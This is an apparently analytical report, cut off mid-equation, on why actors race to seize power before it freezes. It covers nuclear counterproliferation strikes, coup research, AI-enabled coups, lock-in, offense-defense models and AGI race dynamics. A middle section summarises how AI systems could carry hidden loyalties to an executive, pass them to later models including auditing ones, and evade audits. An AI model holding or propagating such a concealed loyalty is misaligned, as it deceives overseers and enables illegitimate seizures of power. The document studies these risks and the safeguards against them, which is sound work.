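In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) looked for every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a government attacked another country's nuclear facilities or considered doing so. They used statistical analysis to find what distinguished these cases from the many in which governments did neither. Their record is more systematic than the famous examples, two raids on reactors and a war with Iran, which can make attacks look like the normal response when time to stop a rival is running out.

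They found that states were more likely to attack, or to consider it, when they had fought the other country before, when its government was highly autocratic, and when the two had very different foreign policy interests. So the same technical deadline worried some governments much more than others. When Britain and France became nuclear powers, their closest allies had no reason to stop them. The attack condition has no separate term for hostility, but hostility affects how much an actor expects to lose if it misses the window.

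Attacks on nuclear programs have mainly targeted Germany, Iraq and Iran, and most took place during wars already under way. Allied forces struck the Norwegian plant that supplied Germany with heavy water, Iraq bombed unfinished Iranian reactors during their war in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi sites in 1991. The clearest exception is Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor. Governments considered attacking other programs, including those of China and North Korea, but decided against it.

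Nine countries followed the United States in building nuclear weapons: the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea. No government bombed any of their programs before they had a weapon. None of the programs that were bombed produced a weapon, but this doesn't show that bombing works, because some, such as Germany's, were far from success anyway.

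Famous raids are easier to remember than decisions to do nothing. Collecting cases in which governments considered an attack but did not launch one reduces this bias but does not remove it. The documents about China stayed secret for decades, and governments that never discussed an attack may have left no documents.

### Why most windows pass without war

If every shift in strength large enough to make bargaining fail in Powell's model led to war, there would have been many more attacks on nuclear programs. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) offers an explanation. Powell treats the shift as given, but most large, rapid shifts happen because a government decides to invest in its military, and that government can anticipate its rival's response.

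In the earlier example, Lowland attacks if one-sided fortifications would raise Upland's chance of winning to 0.9, and that war leaves Upland with only 20. If Lowland can see construction begin, Upland is better off not building, since a peaceful division can give it up to 30. If the fortifications would raise Upland's chance to only 0.7, Lowland would rather settle, and Upland can build in peace. There is no war in either case, because the threat of attack deters Upland from making the investments that Lowland would fight to prevent.

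This explains fairly well why some of these windows passed without an attack. The Soviet Union could build a bomb because stopping it would have done the United States too much harm. Other governments may have given up weapons programs, or never started them, because they expected an attack, and in those cases there would be no conflict to observe.

War becomes possible when a government can build fortifications in secret. Suppose Lowland cannot tell whether Upland is building them. If Upland is not, the two will split the prize evenly, which is worth 25 to Lowland. If it is, Lowland will face finished fortifications and get perhaps 9. Attacking is worth 20, so Lowland should attack if it thinks the chance of secret construction is above about 31 percent. It may therefore attack Upland even if Upland has built nothing.

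Debs and Monteiro find that the more effective a preventive war would be, the more likely it is to hit a country that is not arming, because weaker suspicion is enough to justify it. In the example, if Lowland lost 3 from fighting instead of 5, an attack would be worth 22, and a 19 percent suspicion that its rival was arming would be enough. Debs and Monteiro apply the argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which the United States found no active nuclear weapons program.

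The 2026 attack fits this account only in part. The evidence about Iran's nuclear intentions was ambiguous, as the theory predicts, but the evidence about its missile production was clear, since American officials were quoting monthly figures. By Debs and Monteiro's logic, either Iran should have stopped building missiles that it knew might provoke an attack, or the United States should have decided that an attack was not worth it. Iran may have misjudged how much the United States was willing to sacrifice. It may also have thought that restraint would not protect it, because Israel and the United States had already bombed it once while it was negotiating.

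### When everyone's position is about to freeze

These are all cases of one-sided maturity, where the reason to attack should be strongest, yet most governments held back. But a nuclear weapon protects its owner's territory without letting the owner seize anyone else's at will, so rivals have had less to fear from it than Lowland does from the fortifications in the example. The record is therefore reassuring about rivals who acquire the bomb, and less so about defenses that would let one side attack freely.

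The historical record contains almost nothing about a technology that would protect everyone at once. The closest parallel is a ceasefire in place, an agreement that each army will keep the ground it holds at a set hour. In January 1973 the United States, North Vietnam, South Vietnam and the Communist movement in the South signed one in Paris. In the days before it took effect, Communist units moved into hundreds of hamlets across South Vietnam and raised their flags, and South Vietnamese troops did the same. South Vietnamese marines fought their way to the small port of Cua Viet at about the hour the ceasefire began, and North Vietnamese troops drove them out within days.

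Both sides had also made the kinds of mistakes and preparations that the models describe. When an agreement seemed close in October 1972, some Communist units seized hamlets near Saigon too early. The agreement was delayed, and they lost the hamlets and many soldiers. Meanwhile the United States rushed aircraft and other equipment to South Vietnam, because the agreement would allow South Vietnam only to replace what it already had.

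Seizing a hamlet before the ceasefire in Vietnam took little extra effort for armies already fighting nearby. Contented neighbors at peace would have to start a war, which is a much bigger step. Everyone also knew almost to the hour when the ceasefire would begin, whereas no technology's arrival can be dated so precisely. The fighting continued after the ceasefire, and North Vietnam conquered the South in 1975. In Korea, however, Chinese forces gained ground in an attack near Kumsong two weeks before the July 1953 armistice, and more than seventy years later the armies still face each other along the line where the fighting stopped.

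## Coups and consolidation before safeguards are in place

Power struggles within a state are usually over the government itself, which rivals cannot divide as easily as two states can divide a border province. The people best placed to seize it already work for the ruler. Researchers also have much more evidence about coups than about attacks on nuclear programs. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Rulers who fear a coup often take visible steps to make one harder, so researchers can study what soldiers did next.

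### When a ruler builds a second force

A ruler who distrusts his army may create a presidential guard, militia or militarized police force that reports to him instead of the generals. Political scientists call this *counterbalancing*. For officers considering a coup, the new force resembles Upland's fortifications because it will make the government harder to seize but will take time to recruit and train. If the race argument holds inside states, coup attempts should become more common when rulers create such forces.

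De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, combined data on many countries' security forces over time with sixteen case studies. She found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced their militaries with other security forces, but that these rulers did not face fewer attempts. Creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year. The book that grew out of this work, *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), covers 110 countries over fifty years. She compiled its data from more than 2,200 government documents, memoirs, media stories and other sources (De Bruin 2021, *6+1 Questions*).

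De Bruin found that counterbalancing works mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist a coup. Members of a presidential guard expect a new regime to demote or disband them, because the ousted ruler might use them to fight his way back. The plotters could promise to keep the guard, but the guard has no reason to believe them. Counterbalancing could also prevent plotters from coordinating, since commanders of separate forces rarely meet and would arouse suspicion if they did. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, poor coordination mattered much less than the plotters' inability to make a believable promise in the sixteen attempts De Bruin examined, twelve of which failed.

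A presidential guard also makes it harder to reach the ruler. Matthews (2025), in *If You’ll Be My Bodyguard*, studied coups from 1950 to 2017 and found that plotters who captured the leader were more likely to succeed. Capture seemed less likely when the leader had created a guard before the coup. An officer who thinks a new guard will soon take away his best chance of seizing power is therefore probably right.

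### Deadline or resentment

The timing De Bruin found fits the race argument, because an officer who could seize power now but not a year later has a reason to act now. Resentment explains the timing just as well, because soldiers are likely to resent a rival force most when it is new. De Bruin favors this second explanation. In Hamilton College's 2020 interview *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, she said that counterbalancing can provoke coup attempts because it generates resentment within the armed forces.

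The type of force offers some evidence on whether officers were racing a deadline or acting out of anger. The Strategy Bridge reports that new militias and intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, while new presidential guards and militarized police had no statistically significant effect. If officers were mainly racing a deadline, presidential guards should have provoked them most, since guards stand between plotters and the ruler. A militia takes away the army's special status as the country's armed force, which is a better reason for anger than for haste. Intelligence services fit either explanation, because they humiliate the officers they spy on and will also uncover future plots.

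This evidence isn't strong, since a real effect can be too small or too rare to show up in the statistics. The book's case studies don't consistently match it either. Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone and Fidel Castro in Cuba created paramilitary police and stayed in power. Modibo Keita in Mali built a popular militia and Kwame Nkrumah in Ghana built a presidential guard, but soldiers overthrew both leaders.

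De Bruin's finding that established counterweights do not reduce attempts is a bigger problem for the deadline explanation. Plotters who weigh their chances should attack less often once those chances have fallen, as the attack condition implies. If they don't, the officers who attempt coups may be acting on anger or misjudging their chances, and in either case they would not pay close attention to a closing window. Alternatively, a counterweight may deter about as many officers as it enrages.

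A third explanation, which does not depend on either motive, is that rulers who already expect trouble are more likely to create new forces and would be more likely to face a coup even without them. De Bruin argues that counterbalancing causes the additional attempts but acknowledges that her data cannot rule out this explanation. Gutmann, reviewing the book, wrote that his own research had left him unimpressed with counterbalancing's ability to prevent coups, and that he wanted to see whether the results on coup success held up with other measures of counterbalancing.

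Resentment and a deadline can also work together, with resentment motivating the coup and the deadline determining its date. Looking at when in the year plotters struck could help separate the two. Attempts made while the new force was still recruiting would suggest a deadline, and attempts made after it reached full strength would suggest resentment. The distinction matters to a ruler because he can reduce resentment with pay and promotions, but only speed or secrecy helps against officers trying to act before the force is ready.

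### How a ruler gets out of reach

*Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes* (Svolik 2009) models the same contest within a regime's leadership. A dictator governs with a coalition of allies, and because no court can settle their disputes, only the threat of violence can enforce their agreements. The dictator can use his position to take more power at his allies' expense, perhaps by putting relatives in command of key regiments. The allies try to deter him by threatening a coup, but they see only part of what he is doing and may notice too late to stop him.

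Each time a dictator takes more power without being removed, a later coup becomes less likely to succeed. If this happens often enough, his allies' threat to remove him stops being believable. Svolik calls a dictatorship *contested* while the allies can still remove the ruler and *established* once they cannot. This would explain why some dictators last for days and others for decades. It also means a kind of freeze can occur inside a government without any new technology, once one man has accumulated enough power.

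Dictators have reason to fear their allies. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) report that about two thirds of leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 broke official rules or conventions. Almost half involved the military, and about a third involved open violence. Insiders carried out more than two thirds of the unconstitutional removals. These figures don't show that rulers become safe after passing some threshold. Even if no individual ruler became safer, the risk of removal would appear to fall over time if some dictators were more skillful from the start, because the less skillful ones would lose power early.

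In Svolik's contest, a coming technology can give the ruler's allies a deadline for acting. Suppose that automated forces will soon make whoever controls the government permanently secure, so that V, the value of holding power, is 50. The ruler's allies get half of that, or 25. A coup would succeed half the time and lose them 5 in either case, so it is worth 20 and they leave him alone. But if he completes an automated guard that answers only to him, their share will fall to a tenth, or 5. A coup would then succeed only 15 percent of the time and be worth 2.5, so they would have to accept their smaller share. A coup now is therefore worth more to them than waiting if they think the chance that he is building the guard is above 25 percent.

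A ruler with no plans for a guard could lose power because he cannot prove that he has none, like a state wrongly suspected of arming in secret. He might conclude that he would be safer with a guard.

If the allies attempt a coup and fail, they can bring about the outcome they feared. De Bruin notes that rulers who survive a coup often use it to justify repression. After Turkey's failed 2016 coup, President Erdoğan purged the military and public service, arrested opponents and shut down media organizations.

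Rulers who illegally extend their own power also seem to succeed more often than coup plotters. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival*, which compares leaders who took power by coup with leaders who illegally extended their own, cites a count of 106 attempted extensions between 1945 and 2020, of which 86 succeeded. That is about four in five, compared with nearly half of ordinary coup attempts. Plotters need some officials to take a great risk, while a ruler needs most of them to do nothing. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the count may miss rulers who quietly gave up on extending their terms.

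The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006) that groups that know their power is temporary try to keep it by changing institutions while they can. Their main case is a population that can threaten revolution for a short time. The elite may promise to share its wealth, but it can break the promise once the threat has passed. The population therefore demands the vote, which will still give it influence later.

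Some extensions of democracy can be explained as attempts to make power permanent, so such attempts aren't always bad for everyone else. But generals can have the same motive. Myanmar's military wrote a constitution in 2008 that reserved a quarter of the seats in parliament for itself. It seized power anyway in 2021, so the constitution had evidently not given the generals everything they wanted. An institution lasts only as long as people are willing to obey it, and advanced AI could change that.

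### How AI could replace supporters

In a Forethought report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider AI systems that surpass top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. They expect companies could run millions or billions of copies, each of which might do a month's or a year's thinking in a day. Coups have always needed willing participants, so the reluctance of soldiers and officials to follow illegal orders has been an important check on power. The report describes three ways AI could remove this check.

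*Singular loyalty* means that AI systems openly obey one person or a small group. A president who is commander-in-chief can reasonably ask that military robots follow his orders, and in a crisis there may be little time to debate this. The designers might train the robots to follow both the law and the president without specifying which comes first. Even if nobody intended a coup, a democracy's legitimate president could later discover that the army would help him dissolve the legislature.

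An AI system has a *secret loyalty* if it appears to serve an institution but actually works for someone else. Davidson and his colleagues worry most about executives at AI companies. An executive could instruct the company's internal AI systems to build a secret loyalty into the next generation, which would build it into the one after that, until the military bought systems that had it. In 2025 they thought this would take a lot of technical work and be hard to hide from coworkers. They expected this to change once AI systems did most of the research, because fewer coworkers would be there to notice.

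*Exclusive access* means that a few people can use much more powerful AI than everyone else. The rising cost of training could reduce the number of leading projects. Companies also use models internally before releasing them, and a lead of a few months could grow into an enormous advantage if AI were accelerating its own development. Inside a company, executives might restrict the strongest models on safety grounds and exempt themselves. Someone with exclusive access could use AI to plan a coup or find weaknesses in other people's defenses.

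These advantages reinforce one another. A head of state with the best AI adviser could ask it how to get loyal robots into the army, and an executive with the best research systems could use them to insert loyalties into AI models that outside auditors lack the tools to find.

### Which dangers would end

The Forethought report says that safeguards must be in place by the time AI systems can meaningfully help with a coup. It proposes that AI systems follow the law and refuse to help anyone insert hidden loyalties into AI, and that companies log how staff use the systems. It also recommends that no single person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. More speculatively, it suggests a ban on autonomous weapons firing on a country's own citizens, and off-switches that do not depend on an AI system's own judgment. The table lists the report's four routes to a military coup and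 the safeguard most relevant to each.

| Route to power | Must the army already use autonomous systems? | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Openly loyal forces follow an illegal order | Yes | Command rules that divide control among several people |
| Secretly loyal forces follow a hidden master | Yes | Independent audits and several unconnected suppliers |
| Plotters hack the army's systems | Yes | Using the strongest hacking tools to repair those systems first |
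| Plotters secretly build their own force | No | Outside oversight of weapons research and automated factories |

Hacking and secret building fit the race argument best. Both depend on a lead that disappears as governments repair their systems, watch the factories or gain access to equally good AI. Someone with this lead would know it was unlikely to last, so by the rule for uncertain deadlines he should act soon unless his chances are still improving quickly.

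A plotter who wants AI systems to be secretly loyal to him has to insert that loyalty before auditors can detect it, but he can wait years before ordering the systems to act. He could therefore prepare a coup during that period without others noticing, so a lack of visible activity is especially poor evidence that nobody is preparing one. Later safeguards might not help, because a company's AI systems could pass the loyalty on to every later model, including the ones that perform the audits.

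If the rules for military AI openly require loyalty to one leader above the law, the danger begins when the systems enter service and lasts until someone changes the rules. The critical period is when people are deciding the rules, because whoever is in office then has an advantage that later leaders may not get. This gives a ruler a reason to automate sooner and his opponents a reason to delay.

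Some of the dangers that Davidson and his colleagues fear are not limited to the period before safeguards are in place. A government that collects most of its revenue by taxing AI companies may care less about its citizens' prosperity, as governments that live on oil revenue sometimes do. Cheap AI labor would also let officials use surveillance and selective prosecution on a scale that staff shortages now prevent. These pressures could weaken a democracy slowly, and a safeguard against killer robots would do little about them.

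A leader intent on seizing power would try to remove the safeguards first. The report argues that this would be difficult because a government cannot change its contracts with AI companies on its own, other powerful people would resist losing their say, and removing cheap, well-established safeguards would be hard to justify. The argument about contracts is weaker for a president with a loyal legislature than for a general, because the president could change the law or find a more compliant supplier.

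Davidson and his colleagues also think that many potential plotters are opportunists, who would consider seizing power only if they saw a clear chance. If so, safeguards that prevented such chances would stop most coups, even if a determined plotter could get around them. This matters for the race argument because the prospect of safeguards gives only people who already want power a reason to hurry. Nobody knows how many potential plotters are of each kind.

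### Officers, machines and rival suppliers

De Bruin thinks resentment drives coup attempts against rulers who counterbalance. A rule that makes an AI system refuse to join a coup insults no one, so it should not provoke that resentment. But if a ruler automated the army, officers would see machines take over their profession while they lost the ability to remove the ruler. Both explanations of her finding therefore predict a higher risk of coup attempts in the years before the machines are ready. She warns that her book is about traditional military coups in countries with weaker norms against them than the United States. Officers in an established democracy might publicly object to automation, or resign, without considering a coup.

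Buying military AI from several unconnected suppliers is a form of counterbalancing. In De Bruin's account, counterbalancing works because members of the second force resist a coup when they expect to lose their jobs after it. Robots have no jobs to lose, so systems from a second supplier would resist only if their designers had trained them to do so and they recognized that a coup was under way. If a plotter convinced them that his orders were lawful, having several suppliers would achieve very little.

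Counterbalancing has another drawback that might carry over to machines. De Bruin found that an armed counterweight makes a coup attempt more likely to escalate into civil war, and she contrasts the bloodless Dominican coup of 1963 with the 1965 attempt, which led to civil war. Two automated forces that each classified the other as the usurper could fight without the hesitation that has often stopped soldiers from firing on fellow soldiers. Risking a civil war may still be better than giving one person control of every weapon.

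### After the takeover

Automation that helped someone take power could then help him keep it. In Svolik's model, a dictator becomes safe by gradually gaining power until he no longer needs his allies. The Forethought report points out that a ruler with enough loyal AI systems could replace even the people who helped him seize power. Accomplices who understood this would have a strong reason to refuse, though they might believe a plotter who promised them safety. Strikes and civil disobedience might also fail, since machines could do the strikers' work.

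In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill imagines that Stalin could upload his mind, or train an AI to imitate him closely, and then staff the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. The example is extreme, but it shows why a dictator's death might no longer offer the usual way out of a dictatorship. Stalin's colleagues began to reverse some of his policies soon after he died in 1953, but copies of him in all the important posts would have left nobody to do so.

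A legitimate government could use the same methods. MacAskill describes how a dominant power could give an AGI the goal of enforcing a constitution and put it in charge of all military and police robots. The government would store copies of the AGI in several places in case one was destroyed, and periodically reload the original to check that the working systems had not drifted from their purpose. He compares this to being able to ask Madison and Hamilton what they meant.

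In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, crowds wanted the vote because it was harder to take back than a promise. A constitution enforced in this way would be much harder to take back than the vote. That would greatly benefit the citizens of a democracy whose constitution had no serious flaws, but it would badly harm anyone the constitution left out. The same method would enforce a dictator's decree just as reliably. Groups that hold power for a short time would therefore have far more reason to write the rules themselves than the drafters of Myanmar's constitution did.

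### From ten years to forty

Rulers never need a method that would keep them in power forever if each secure period gives them time to secure a longer one. In MacAskill's example of a world government, ten secure years can give the rulers time to secure twenty more, and those twenty can lead to another forty. He calls this process *lock-in escape velocity*.

Suppose a group in power has a one-in-ten chance of losing it in the first decade, and the same chance in each later period, with each period twice as long as the one before. After five periods, or 310 years, the group would still be in power 59 percent of the time. If the yearly risk stayed at its first-decade level of about 1 percent, the chance of lasting that long would be only about 4 percent. Holding power this way therefore requires the yearly risk to fall at least as fast as the periods lengthen. MacAskill thinks advanced AI could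 lower the risk this way by improving prediction, preventing rebellion and eventually leaving no disruptive technologies to invent. A mistake in an early period would still end the group's rule.

The difference between these two cases matters less to the ruler than to everyone who comes after him. With the discount factor of 0.98 used earlier, V is about 40 if the stretches keep doubling and about 33 if the yearly risk stays near 1 percent. Both values are above 25, the point at which attacking becomes worthwhile for the challenger with 0.3 of the prize. If the leaders were secure for the first decade and then faced the old 20 percent yearly risk, V would be about 12 and attacking would not be worthwhile. Escape velocity therefore mainly determines whether the result lasts for centuries, and it adds much more to the motives of people who care about the distant future, such as committed ideologues,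 than to those of other people.

MacAskill adds that entrenchment can grow in extent as well as duration. A group might first secure its hold on office and only later entrench particular laws. This makes it hard for opponents to know when to resist, because the early steps may look like ordinary politics and the later ones may be impossible to stop. The ruler's allies in Svolik's model face a similar difficulty, but as insiders they watch the ruler closely, while voters have to rely on what they read.

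On this view, the point of no return could come well before the technology that makes lasting control possible, and MacAskill thinks it may already be possible to reach escape velocity. He suggests the American founders might turn out to have done so. They wrote liberal values into a constitution, and those values have survived in recognizable form for more than two centuries. If the United States leads in advanced AI and builds institutions on the same ideas, the founders will have shaped the very long run.

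Nobody in 1787 was planning for AGI, so the example is better evidence of how values can persist than of why people would race to lock them in. A politician today could plan for AGI without yet controlling any advanced AI. He would only need to be in office, or to have chosen the people in office, when it arrived.

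## Rivalry over advanced AI

Governments, like politicians, have reason to care about who leads when AGI arrives, but it is less clear that AGI would freeze the distribution of power. If AI mainly helped attackers, as *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts it will in some fields, no position would become secure, so nobody would face a deadline for taking one. The race argument holds only if AI favors defenders eventually but not from the start.

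### More effort can help attackers first

Strategists often express the offense-defense balance as a ratio, such as three to one when an attacker must spend three times as much as the defender to win. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that the ratio can change when both sides spend more. A wall along half a border does little good because an invader can go around it, so doubling its length to cover the whole border makes it far more than twice as useful. They mention France's Maginot Line, which stopped short of the Belgian border partly because of its cost. Germany exploited the gap when it invaded in 1940.

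In their model of an invasion, a border has ten points where an invader could cross, and each side can fit at most one unit of force at each point. The attacker loses two units for every defending unit it destroys. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its force evenly. If each side has one unit, the attacker sends all of it to a single point, where it meets a tenth of a unit, and 0.8 gets through. If each side has two units, 1.2 get through. With four units each, the figure falls back to 0.8. With five each, it is zero, because the defender has half a unit at every point, enough to destroy the one unit the attacker can send there.

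Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in the search for software flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender look for them separately. If each finds 10, the defender will on average have found one of the attacker's ten, leaving nine that the attacker can use. The number of usable flaws rises to 25 if each finds 50, then falls to nine if each finds 90 and to zero if both find all 100.

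In this model, better AI tools for finding flaws have the same effect as spending more on searching. Attacks may therefore succeed more often for a period before defenses become nearly perfect, much as Kent's path to strong missile shields led through a sinkhole. For a challenger, this period could be the best time to act, since its chance of success would be near its peak and whatever it took would later be safe.

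The pattern depends on two conditions: the number of places to attack is limited, and the defender has the advantage wherever both sides make the same effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe think these conditions may hold for defense against drone swarms but probably not for missile defense. Control of a network or a border might therefore become fixed as spending grows, while cities remain exposed to missiles.

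They were also unsure which side automated searching for flaws would help in the short run. More searching tends to help attackers at first, but AI tools may all find the same flaws, which helps defenders. If both sides used the same tool on the same program and it always found the same flaws, the defender would know about every flaw the attacker found. They thought that in the long run, tools that found most flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones would decisively favor defense.

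### Finding flaws and fixing them

In the model, a flaw is harmless once the defender has found it, but in practice someone has to write a repair and every user of the program has to install it. The table shows how many usable flaws the attacker would have if the defender repaired only some of the flaws it found.

| Flaws found by each side, out of 100 | Defender repairs all it finds | Repairs 80% | Repairs 50% |
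|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 50 | 25 | 30 | 38 |
| 90 | 9 | 25 | 50 |
| 100 | 0 | 20 | 50 |

If defenders repair no more than half of the flaws they find, better tools never help them more than they help attackers. The number of usable flaws rises until every flaw has been found, then stays level. So AI would not create a freeze in computer security, however good it became at finding flaws.

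This is a realistic worry for organizations with little money or expertise. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organizations that are slow to adopt new defenses, raises a similar objection to Garfinkel and Dafoe's result. The result matters only if companies invest in defense, because an attacker who invests a little will beat a defender who invests nothing. Some companies have begun to invest in AI-driven defenses, so large technology firms might become secure while hospitals and small suppliers do not.

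According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the most recent general assessment, AI built to defend against AI-enabled threats may also speed up offense, and may shift the balance between offense and defense unpredictably. The report cites a study suggesting that offense already has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase that advantage. A government that wanted to act just before a freeze would have trouble working out whether one was coming, let alone when.

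*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) recommends not spending much effort on whether AI favors attackers or defenders. People use "offense-defense balance" to mean several things, including the cost of attacking, the damage an attack does, and how easily one side can coerce the other. Whichever side has the advantage, the goal is to push the balance further toward defense. That is sensible advice for people who protect networks. But for anyone worried about a race to hold power, it matters which way the balance is shifting and when, because progress toward strong defenses would bring the deadline for that race closer.

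### Racing to dominate and racing for position

A government might race to develop advanced AI because it thinks the winner could overpower everyone else, or because it fears a rival will win and do so. This is *racing to dominate*. A government might instead expect AI to make every country safe from conquest, and hurry to take land or other assets before that happens. This is *racing for position*, as in the story of Upland and Lowland when the fortifications protect both countries.

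These motives favor different behavior. A government racing to dominate wants to be ahead in AI itself, and it loses its reason to race if its rivals' defenses improve as quickly as its own weapons. The same improvement gives a government racing for position less time to act, and so more reason to hurry. It may not need the best AI, as long as it holds what it wants when defenses mature.

Writers on AI rivalry mostly describe a race to dominate. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares a country that had the only superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller lists the powers that AGI's advocates expect it to bring, including irresistible weapons, explosive growth and control over a rival's politics. Only one item on his list, invulnerability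 to attack, is defensive, and only one country would have it. MacAskill's essay on the distribution of power comes closer to describing the race this report covers, because the freeze he discusses could protect many countries at once.

The two motives overlap when a country gets AGI first but expects to lose its lead, because it can overpower others now but may soon be unable to.

### When a preventive attack is likeliest

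In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) assume that AGI could radically change the balance of power, and ask whether states would go to war to gain its advantages or deny them to rivals. They set out the variables that make preventive war more or less likely, consider how these apply to AGI, and work through three scenarios. They conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a country is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

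The attack condition suggests why. Suppose that Upland alone has AGI and would win a war against Lowland nine times in ten, but that Lowland will have AGI next year and both will then be secure with half the prize. If the prize, V, is worth 50 and fighting brings a loss of 5, attacking now is worth 40 to Upland and waiting is worth 25. Lowland has a weaker incentive to attack before Upland gets AGI, because it would win only half the time. Attacking would be worth 20 to Lowland and an even split 25, so it would attack only if it thought Upland was likely enough to use AGI against it.

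The same arithmetic helps show why the absolute risk might be low. If Lowland could inflict a loss of 20 instead of 5, Upland would gain nothing by attacking. A country with nuclear weapons can inflict far more than that.

A monopoly on AGI might also be easier to preserve without a war. A country in the lead could use its AI to hack a rival and slow its research, or deny it advanced chips, before considering missiles. The finding concerns preventive attacks, so it does not show that the leading country would try to conquer its rivals.

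Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game about the AI race in which teams usually represent AI companies and governments, such as those of the United States and China. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reported the developers' finding that teams playing governments sometimes use military action when they see themselves falling behind, to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI. Those teams are trying to prevent a monopoly, which Burdette and Demelash consider the less likely cause of war.

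The game cannot settle the disagreement, because nobody dies in it and players may attack to see what happens. But it shows that informed people can persuade themselves to attack when they believe they are about to lose permanently. In most of these scenarios, the motive is fear of being dominated. A laggard that expected AGI to protect everybody would have no reason to bomb the leader's data centers.

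### Threats of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using this fear to keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then the head of Scale AI. They called their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one country made an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might covertly degrade a training run, the long computation that produces a new AI model, or go as far as physically destroying data centers. The threat of sabotage is meant to deter countries from making such a bid.

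"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that rivals would have to act whether or not they expected the leading country to keep control of a superintelligent AI. Losing control would endanger everyone's survival, and keeping it would endanger the rivals' survival. The paper's strategy combines mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) with keeping AI capabilities away from terrorists and staying competitive.

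Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, summarizes the objections that he and two RAND colleagues raised:

- Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so the threat is not credible.
- Neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, and no obvious threshold marks the point at which to attack.
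- A country that reached superintelligence before its rivals struck could prevent them from striking, so the threat may encourage it to hurry.
- Both sides would watch each other so anxiously that a misreading could start a war, in what the RAND critics call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

He adds that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Mutual assured destruction was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first.

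The charge that the threat is not credible and the charge that it is too easily triggered can both be right if they apply to different kinds of attack. A missile campaign against hundreds of sites would be too dangerous to carry out unless disaster were otherwise certain. Covert sabotage is much less dangerous, so a government might try it on slight suspicion.

The earlier example of secret fortifications shows how slight a suspicion can justify sabotage. Lowland expects a payoff of 25 if Upland is not building them and 9 if it is. If sabotage would reliably stop the work and reduce Lowland's payoff by only 1, Lowland should sabotage Upland whenever it thinks the chance of secret building is above about 6 percent. If Upland would retaliate and increase that loss to 8, the threshold would be 50 percent. A low threshold makes the threat of sabotage believable, but it also means that a country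 might sabotage a rival that is doing nothing wrong.

Hendrycks and a coauthor have replied to critics, arguing mainly that governments that expected a rival to become all-powerful would probably be afraid enough to try to stop it, whether or not a doctrine called for this. That argument is hard to dismiss. The third objection is the most damaging, because a country close to success would have a reason to speed up just when MAIM depends on it slowing down.

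MAIM also addresses only races for dominance in AI. Even if it prevented any state from gaining a one-sided advantage, a government could still seize a disputed island before AI-enabled defenses made that impossible. Rivals would not have threatened sabotage in response, because the seizure isn't a bid for dominance in AI.

### The race as a game

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, worked out when two countries would race even though both would be better off going slowly. Each country chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. The model has four quantities:

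- A is what the country that gets there first receives.
- B is what the other country receives, because it can still use the technology.
- c is a cost that both suffer if either accelerates, from misuse, loss of control of the AI, or conflict between the great powers.
- x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace still wins against one that accelerates, which is less than one half.

If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance from 0.5 to 1 − x, so it should do so if

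(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.2, the left side is 0.3 × 60 = 18. The table shows one country's expected payoff when the shared cost is below 18 and when it is above 18.

| Shared cost c | Both keep to baseline | Only this country accelerates | Only the rival accelerates | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 78 | 42 | 60 |
| 30 | 70 | 58 | 22 | 40 |

When the cost is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does. Both end up with 60 when they could have had 70, which is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. When the cost is 30, neither wants to be the only one accelerating, so a slow race is stable if each trusts the other. But a country that expects the other to accelerate should do so too, because the danger will exist anyway and accelerating at least gives it an even chance of winning. Abraham and colleagues therefore conclude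 that even a shared belief in the danger is not enough, and that each country needs a way to verify what the other is doing.

They also let the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. Work on AI brings some benefits along the way, which they write as C per round if both keep to the baseline, D if both accelerate, and F for a country that accelerates alone. Let p be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round. Suppose that the countries agree to go slowly, and that if either breaks the agreement, both will accelerate from then on. The agreement holds if

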